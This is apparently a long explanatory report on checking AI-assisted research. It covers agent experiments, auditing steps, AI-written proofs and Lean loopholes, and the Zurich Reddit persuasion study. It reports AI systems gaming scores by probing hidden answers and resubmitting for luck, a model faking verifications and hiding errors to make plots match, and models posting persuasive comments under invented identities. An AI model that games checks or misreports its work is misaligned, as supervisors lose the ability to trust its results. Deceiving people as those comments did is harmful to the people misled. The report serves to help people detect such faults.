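These problems gave the models one advantage, a quick and reliable score they could use to check their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts Claude was compared with had seen their scores. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

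The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The most successful experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A supervisor should therefore not assume an agent has checked whether its results are noise just because it chooses good experiments.

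### A physicist supervises Claude

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of supervising an AI agent. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, had Claude Opus 4.5 write a theoretical physics paper while he gave only written instructions and never edited a file. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the essay.

Collisions between electrons and positrons, their antiparticles, produce a spray of debris, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He had three models propose plans and merged the plans into a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary of each task to a file, since it is better at looking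 things up than at remembering them.

In an early, minor sign of trouble, Claude announced that it had finished the first stage after 7 of its 14 tasks. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft, which Schwartz then read. The equations looked professional, and the theory matched the simulations.

He asked Claude to compare the draft with its own notes, and it found a wrong formula. When he questioned a term that looked odd, Claude admitted that it had been masking a problem. It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it decided it was too large, then smoothed the curve, and the resulting plot looked just as a physicist would hope.

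The worst mistake was in the central formula, which all the later calculations depended on. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude then derived the right formula after a two-sentence instruction.

Asking Claude to check its own work was unreliable. It would say it had verified something when it had not, and one of its "verification" documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper. It also tended to stop after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found no more. Standard checks from his field worked better, and each turned up bugs. For example, a prediction should stay the same when an arbitrary scale in the calculation changes, and it should agree with known results in simpler cases. Claude had to be told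 which checks to do, but then did each in about five minutes. He would expect a student new to them to need two weeks for each.

He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught errors in each other's work, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But in a few places all three missed the same kind of term.

Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student. He calls this a tenfold gain, and his figures imply a gain of between six and eleven times. No comparison project exists to test the estimate, but it would have to be very far off for the gain to disappear. The draft took three days, and getting the results right took about a week. Somebody without his expertise could have stopped on the third day with a plausible paper whose main formula was wrong.

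Supervision is easier when there is a known way to test the result. In a roundup of AI research news, Anthropic (2026) describes a later project on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists worked out the simplest cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. A correct formula has to satisfy equations that physicists already know, and this one did.

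### The replication games

Schwartz worked alone in his own speciality. A randomized experiment offers better evidence on how people and AI work together, although it used older models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven "replication games" held between February and November 2024, with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received an article from a leading social science journal, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further checks on the findings.

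Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, to use ChatGPT however they liked, or to be led by ChatGPT. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the reasoning, and members only passed files and commands back and forth. They were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
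| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% figure is out of date because the AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people did by hand what an agent now does by itself. The gap had already narrowed slightly by the last event. The agents in Kohler and colleagues' 2026 tests did much better, although on a different measure.

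The result for the AI-assisted teams is more worrying, because they could read the code just as well as the teams without AI, yet found fewer than half as many major errors. The reason is unclear. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much, although the assisted teams that used it less found fewer errors, a difference that could easily be chance. The games show that adding AI to a competent team does not automatically make it better at finding mistakes.

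### Research without a cheap check

In all these cases, someone could eventually find out whether the agent was right. That is much harder for some questions in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several teams have tried automating the parts of this research that are easy to score, and their experiments show how much the results depend on the score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model whose answers are often wrong. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker model and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6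 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score, but not the correct answers. An agent would pick a test question with two possible answers, submit each answer in turn while keeping its other predictions the same, and learn which was correct by comparing the scores. On another task, in which a model had to judge whether computer programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

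Some of the agents' ideas held up on new data. Wen and colleagues took two ideas developed for judging chatbot answers and tried them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top-scoring ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but the high score still did not guarantee that the method would be useful in production.

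In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used stricter safeguards. Their agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, and the system then locked the description. A second model compared the description with the code. On a further test hidden from the agents, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten problems.

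Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The true number may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. The best methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers had one attempt each, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150.

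Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that success of this kind will not carry over to the questions that matter most, such as whether a future, more capable system will behave well when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely test that by giving the system the chance to do harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence like tests on weaker models, and experts disagree about how much such evidence proves. Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot, mainly because training a model to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes reviewers notice.

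Repetition makes this worse. If a reviewer catches 90% of faulty analyses and an agent submits ten different faulty ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In most fields a later experiment would expose the mistake, but with a dangerous AI system, the first clear evidence might be the harm it causes.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is secretly plotting and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They also expect studies run by the same model to share flaws.

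This argument is about future research, and the experiments so far can neither confirm nor refute it. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against it, because their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly did well in a separate, open-ended audit. But that audit also measures behaviour that researchers already know how to provoke. The disagreement is about whether methods that work on measurable problems will also work on problems that are hard to measure, which nobody can easily check. A milder version of the problem exists in any field where experiments are slow or results are ambiguous.

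### How to audit an agent's work

A supervisor or outside auditor can find most of the faults described here in five steps.

1. Keep complete logs where the agent cannot change them. Save every instruction, command, version of the code and output, including the failed runs. Wen and colleagues stored theirs outside the agents' workspace so that the agents could not delete them by accident. When reading the logs, give more weight to what the agent did than to its explanations, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour.

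2. Count all the runs. Compare the number of experiments in the logs with the number in the paper, and ask what happened to the rest. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the best will typically look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. Repeat the winning experiment with several new seeds, on data that played no part in choosing it, and report the average and the spread.

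3. Rerun everything from a clean start. Copy only the original data and the final code to a new machine, and regenerate every number and figure. Check that the program reads the whole dataset, which would have exposed the undisclosed subsets that Luo and colleagues found. Look in the code for numbers that somebody typed in by hand. A rerun won't catch a wrong formula, though.

4. Plant known answers. Make 20 copies of the data, shuffle the outcomes so that there is nothing to find, and give them to the agent with the usual instructions. At the usual 5% threshold it should report an effect in about one of them. If it reports one in eight, it is searching until something turns up. Then add an effect of known size to another copy and see whether the agent finds it. It is also worth including a faulty test, as Vaid did, to see whether the agent reports it or works around it.

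5. Have someone else reimplement the key result. Give them the written description but not the code, since anyone who has seen the code may repeat its mistakes. A model from another company can do a first version cheaply. But Schwartz's three models sometimes missed the same terms, so a specialist should also compare the result with a case whose answer is already known. If the description is too vague to work from, the paper needs rewriting before anyone can judge the result.

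## Checking a proof that an AI has written

The whole argument of a mathematical proof is on the page, so a referee has no experiment to repeat. But most referees look for the hard part, work through it slowly and skim the routine steps. Human authors make this possible by explaining the new idea early and taking the most care where they struggled.

Proofs by language models often mislead a referee who concentrates on the steps where people tend to go wrong. The prose is equally fluent throughout, so it doesn't show which steps are difficult. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes two typical faults: citing a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, says in the article that nobody who understood the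 vocabulary would make some of these mistakes. Experience of human errors is therefore a poor guide to where to look. If a proof has 40 steps and one error, equally likely to be in any of them, a referee with time to check 10 steps has a one in four chance of catching it.

### First Proof's first batch

Abouzaid and three colleagues lead First Proof, the most careful attempt so far to measure how often AI-written proofs are correct. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have not yet published, so a model cannot have read the answers. Daniel Spielman, a contributor, told Scientific American that almost all papers about using language models are written by the companies that sell them, and so read a bit like advertising.

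In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems with encrypted solutions and gave everyone about a week to solve them. The problems were lemmas, small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to larger ones. In the organizers' own tests, public models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. Tamara Kolda had contributed the other problem. She writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both models tested used a published technique without citing it. She suspected a source only because their solutions were so alike, and she had to find it herself.

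Companies did better with their internal systems. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Together the two companies solved perhaps eight problems. But people outside the companies could not tell how much humans had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry and had picked the best of several attempts on some problems. The organizers had said in *First Proof* (2026) that their list was not yet a benchmark. They had no funding and no formal grading, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

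### The second batch

The organizers were much stricter the second time, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public, and promised not to work for AI companies between March and September. A specialist checked each human solution. The contributors then tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers dropped two problems, one because it reduced immediately to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten problems, so the batch was probably harder than an average set of lemmas.

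Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which were harnesses, or programs that call public models many times and have them check each other's work. The organizers ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. Thirty referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote them. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

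For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, meaning it received one of the two top ratings. One system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations in a new way that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in geometry. Passing was easier than being accepted by a journal, because a correct proof received at least "minor revisions" however poor its writing or citations. Some passing solutions to Problem 2 took phrases and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor without citing it.

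The referees often found that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to Problem 1 was an attempt to prove the opposite of the right answer, and most of it verified a condition the argument didn't need. Another was correct, but one referee called its outline of the remaining argument misleading at best, and a referee who relied on that outline would have looked in the wrong place.

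ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 a problem. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used the same model, cost between $36 and $951 a problem, with the most spent on Problem 4. The referees' time was a bigger burden than the money. Thirty of them met for two days to grade 39 solutions, about one and a half expert-days for each. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called the work "painful" and "thankless" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

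### Who paid for it

The organizers asked for donations from the companies whose systems they considered testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gave money. An obvious objection is that AI companies should not help to fund a test of AI. The organizers say that the donations carried no conditions and paid for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. None of the money went to the editorial board or the directors. The foundation publishes its expenses, along with the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs.

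Blind grading and published reports make it hard to favour a donor's system, and neither donor's own entry has come first in a graded batch. These safeguards do less to stop an organization that needs further donations from choosing tests its donors like. Scientific American reports on a declaration in which mathematicians ask for independent funding, partly because companies may favour questions that show off their models over questions that matter to mathematics.

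### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published its third batch of results on 14 October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that human solutions could now run to 12 pages and that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores for correctness: ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

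| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil: problems solved | 7 | 9 |
| ProofCouncil: total cost | $3,186 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone: problems solved | 5 | 7 |
| OpenAI's model alone: total cost | $117 | $36 |

The June counts depend on one or two borderline verdicts. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) credits ProofCouncil with six correct solutions. By First Proof's own count, the cost per correct solution fell from about $455 to $210 for ProofCouncil and from $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model.

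Scores in October ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose points, while an unanswered problem scored zero. Siege left five problems unanswered, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Withholding a proof also saves referees the time of checking it. The writing improved less than the mathematics. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, and the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

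Other models could take over some of the refereeing, if they are reliable enough. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the second batch's verdicts to test AI graders, which must not have access to the published referee reports. The software around the graders can also fail. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a model falsely claimed that it had solved a problem and that a known bound could be improved. Two AI reviewers rejected the proof on its merits. The third returned a technical error, which the system also recorded as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. This did no harm in that run, but the same rule could reject a correct proof because a server was down.

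### What a Lean certificate settles

In Lean, as in the proof assistants that checked the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem, a small kernel checks every step of a proof, so a referee no longer has to judge the argument. The formal statement may still differ from the intended theorem, however, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kernel's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the result is new or important. Acceptance also doesn't show that an accompanying paper is correct, because the argument in English may differ from the one in the file.

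A Lean file can also compile without containing a complete proof. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing step, and the file still compiles with only a warning. An author can instead declare a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most ordinary proofs use only three standard axioms, and a "sorry" appears in the list as an extra one.

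Changed definitions are harder to notice. If a file defines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1", a theorem about primes in that file may be true and easy to prove but irrelevant. Technical tricks are also possible, because Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel, and a submitted file can run its own code while Lean compiles it.

Even an honest file with the usual definitions can prove the wrong thing. Suppose that someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. One way to put this is that beyond every number N there are two different primes whose difference, squared, is at most 4. Squaring avoids having to specify which prime is larger. In Lean the statement is:

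`theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4`

Here ℕ is the set of natural numbers, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean's subtraction on ℕ gives 0 whenever the second number is larger, as in 3 − 4. A mathematician glancing at the statement would probably miss this and approve it.

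Let N be 100, p be 101 and q be 997. Then p − q is 0, and so is its square, which is at most 4. Any two primes will do if p is the smaller. The theorem therefore follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a correct proof of it doesn't establish anything about twin primes. Replacing the last two conditions with q = p + 2 solves the problem, because adding natural numbers in Lean gives the usual result. Division can cause similar errors, since 1/2 and 1/0 are both 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

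A person who found such a short proof of a famous conjecture would suspect an error in the formal statement. An AI system that only has to produce a proof Lean accepts has less reason to suspect one, and it may search until it finds the loophole. A faulty statement can also be trivially false, as Fermat's last theorem is if zero counts as a natural number.

### Misstated problems

Such cases have occurred with real problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an experiment in which another team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. For two others it settled only some of the parts or a variant, and both remained open.

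The seventh, Problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of all natural numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share never approaches a single value. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up one in nine of the numbers up to 999 but more than half of those up to 1,999, and their share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as the range grows. This set therefore has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9. The agent disproved part of Problem 741 for exact density and proved the same part for upper density. The version with lower density was still open. Each version is faithful to some reading of the problem, so Lean could not have determined which one Erdős meant.

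A problem's written statement may also be easier than intended before anyone formalizes it. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean as the problem was then stated on Bloom's website. That version was easier than one Erdős had published with three co-authors in 1996. The proof was correct and the Lean statement matched the website, so it took someone who knew the 1996 paper to notice the difference.

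### How to guard the statement

The best protection is to keep whoever writes the proof from choosing the formal statement to be proved. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for their benchmark of 68 open conjectures. They took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public registry, and where it offered several versions, Bloom picked the most representative. A program drafted the other 18, and Bloom read each one to confirm that it matched the original problem. Statements in a public registry usually predate the proof, so nobody has altered them to suit it, and many people have had a chance to spot errors.

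The submitted proofs then went through Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. It receives a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof, and compiles each in isolation. It accepts the proof only if three conditions hold:

- The theorem in the proof file is identical to the trusted one, as is every definition it depends on.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond those the user allows.
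- The whole proof passes when the kernel checks it again from the beginning.

Together these conditions catch the missing steps, added axioms, altered definitions and attempts to avoid the kernel. But Comparator would still have accepted the false version of the twin prime conjecture if it had been in the trusted file, so people have to read the statement to catch that kind of error.

Reusing definitions from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library, shortens this reading. So many theorems depend on Mathlib's definition of a prime that someone would probably have noticed a mistake in it long ago. A reader can concentrate on the file's new definitions and test them on simple examples. For the twin primes, two pairs are enough to expose the error. The formal condition should accept 11 and 13 and reject 101 and 997, but it accepts both pairs. For a more complicated definition, the author can prove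 a few familiar facts about it in Lean.

With trusted statements in place, Adamczewski and Bloom could test five models on all 68 conjectures, 340 attempts in total, without referees judging the proofs. First Proof, by contrast, has to assemble its referees again for every new round. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures within a budget of $300 each, and the other models resolved none. A drawback of formal checking is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, for instance because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. The two tests therefore measure somewhat different abilities.

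### From a few minutes to more than a day

How hard a result is to check depends more on its form than on its importance. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The inverse of this map, (u, v) ↦ (u − v², v), also uses only polynomials. The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches space near each point, equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

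In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. Readers can check it without knowing how the model found it. They can multiply out the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then put two different points into the map and see that both give the same result, which is impossible for a map with an inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls it extremely quick to verify. Formalization would add little certainty to a calculation that thousands of people can repeat.

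Most theorems cover infinitely many cases and can't be checked by testing a single object. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them from Erdős, with Lean files. A reader can run the files to check the proofs, then compare each formal statement with the original problem. This still requires people who know each subject, but it takes them much less time than following ten unfamiliar proofs.

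The statement VP ≠ VNP needs more careful reading. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two differ only in their signs for larger matrices as well, yet there are fast ways to compute the determinant and nobody knew of one for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

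To confirm that the Lean theorems mean this, a reader has to check the definitions of a computation and its size, and then the order of the quantifiers. The right statement is that for every polynomial f there is some n for which the n × n permanent needs more than f(n) operations. With the order swapped, the claim would be that for every n above 1 there is some polynomial f for which this holds, which is trivial because f can be 0. A specialist can check such points without reading either proof. With two Lean versions, a specialist can also check whether one formal statement implies the other, which guards against a slip in just one of them.

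Running the check can take time. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes machine-generated proofs about semigroups, which are sets with a rule for combining elements, like multiplication. The median proof was 334 lines long, short enough for a person to read. The longest had 333,557 lines, and Lean took more than a day to build it on one processor core.

When many proofs are released at once, reading the formal statements becomes the slowest part of checking them. In early October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of preprints, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal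 for research at this level.

### When to ask for a formal proof

Editors and readers should choose how to check a proof based on how hard it is to follow and how much other work will depend on it. Formalization moves most of the work of checking from the referees to the author, who can have a model do much of it. So it is reasonable to ask for a formalization from someone who submits a long proof that no person has fully understood. But referees are still better at judging whether a result is new, properly credited and clearly explained.

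| The result | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| A short proof of a modest lemma, in an area where a willing specialist is available | Human refereeing. The author should mark the hard steps and confirm that each cited theorem says what the proof needs. |
| A counterexample or other object that anyone can test directly | Human refereeing, with the calculation repeated in two independent programs. |
| A long proof with many cases or heavy calculation, about concepts already in Mathlib | Formalization, with a specialist reading the statement and any new definitions. |
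| A large batch of AI-written proofs | Formalization first. Referees then read only the statements, and the proofs that seem worth explaining. |
| A solution to a famous problem, or a theorem that much other work will use | Both. Lean establishes correctness, and referees check the statement, the credit and the explanation. |
| A long proof in a field whose basic concepts are missing from Mathlib | Human refereeing, with formal proofs of the riskiest lemmas if those are easier to state. |

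Requiring formalization for everything would be a mistake. Some fields would first have to spend years writing the missing definitions, and authors with little money for computing would be at a disadvantage. First Proof already raises this second concern about the best harnesses. An editor who asks for a formal proof should have a specialist approve the formal statement of the theorem before the author starts. Otherwise the author may spend weeks, or thousands of dollars, proving the wrong theorem.

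## Consent, honesty and disclosure

Science can lose a correct result if researchers deceived people to get it or conceal how they got it. They may have to abandon the paper, and the people who supplied the data may refuse to help the next team. Researchers also can't obtain missing consent once an experiment is over, as they could add a missing step to a proof when a referee asks for it.

### The Zurich experiment

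From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by language models on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to those whose arguments they find convincing. The forum has about 3.8 million members, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI.

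The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a randomized experiment with three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post they were answering. In the personalized condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. According to the draft, a researcher reviewed the comments to make sure none was harmful or unethical.

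Generic comments earned a delta 17% of the time, personalized ones 18% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for people's comments. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, made no measurable difference. The team dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If those posts were spread evenly across the conditions and none had produced a delta, the generic rate would still be about 8%, so the deletions alone probably don't explain the gap with people's comments.

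More seriously, the accounts lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. If the team reviewed every comment, as it says, a person approved each of these claims. Every condition allowed invented experiences, so the experiment cannot separate the persuasive effect of the arguments from that of the lies.

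The draft also says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described the review differently. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that, according to the forum's moderators, the team later added personalization without a new ethics review. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the profiling prompt falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

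The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. By then the moderators had complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so and that the study would have been impossible if they had disclosed the AI. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and within days the team decided not to publish.

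Copies of the draft still circulate, so people can repeat its figures although no journal has reviewed them. Other researchers have made some use of the comments, which became public. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments' persuasive tactics, but also notes members' doubts about whether the accounts had been arguing with people or with other bots. The draft presents it as a sign of success that no user voiced a suspicion of AI. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, had recognized one of the accounts as a bot and not reported it.

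MacGregor told the podcast Community Signal that the researchers best equipped to help communities deal with AI manipulation "are now distrusted because of this experiment". He had opposed publication because he feared that success in a prominent journal would attract more teams. The moderators had helped with many earlier studies and say they still welcome researchers who ask first. Reddit has improved its tools for detecting accounts like those in the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and these tools may also hinder careful experiments. The total loss is hard to measure because studies that communities turn away usually leave no record.

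### Similar evidence, with consent

A year earlier, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had studied the same question with 820 people who had agreed to take part. Each debated a person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent received personal details that the participant had supplied in a questionnaire, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the people it debated had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If a human opponent would move a third of participants, GPT-4 with these details would move nearly half.

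The Zurich team cited this experiment and objected that paid participants know someone is observing them. This is a real weakness, and a forum where people already argue is a more natural setting. But the team could have kept most of the realism by asking the moderators to recruit volunteers who accepted that some replies to their posts over the next few months might come from AI. A reader of Retraction Watch's report suggested a similar approach, based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret in advance. The volunteers would have been more suspicious than usual, which might have lowered the persuasion rates, but the team could have published them. OpenAI avoided deceiving anyone by testing its models on a downloaded copy of the forum.

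Studies that stay in the literature can also be corrected. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that talking with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the team later found inconsistencies in their data. They gave the journal the raw data and a new analysis with similar results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the finding in two experiments. The Zurich figures may be just as sound, but they have not been checked in these ways.

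### When deception is acceptable

Psychologists often have to withhold something from participants. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study is valuable enough, no effective alternative exists, and the researchers don't expect it to cause severe distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data. The Zurich team had alternatives, and it told the moderators first. Weeks after the exposure, MacGregor still did not know whether everyone who had interacted with the accounts would hear from the team.

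*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) shows how little deception a study may need. Participants rated posts without knowing that AI had altered some of them, because knowing would have changed their ratings. But they had signed up for a study and could leave at any time, and the researchers told them everything afterwards.

Reading what people have already posted is less intrusive than arguing with them, but it can still cause harm. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper because it had distressed the community it studied, and cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. A forum can also be harmed if its members stop believing that they are talking to people, which no individual consent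 form covers. Researchers should therefore ask the moderators as well as an ethics committee, treat the committee's advice as binding even where the law does not, and consult it again whenever the study design changes.

### Confidential data

Pasting an interview transcript into a chatbot sends it to a company, which participants in a university study have usually not agreed to. Removing names may not be enough, because a model can infer a lot about someone from the way they write and what they mention. Users also can't rely on being able to delete a conversation. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order stood for several months and exempted some business customers, including those whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

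The safest option for sensitive data is a model that runs on the institution's own computers. The next best is usually a contract that bars the provider from storing the data or training on it, and the consent form should mention this arrangement. Consumer chatbots are suitable only for material the researchers would be willing to publish. For the same reason, major US funders forbid reviewers from uploading grant applications to public AI services.

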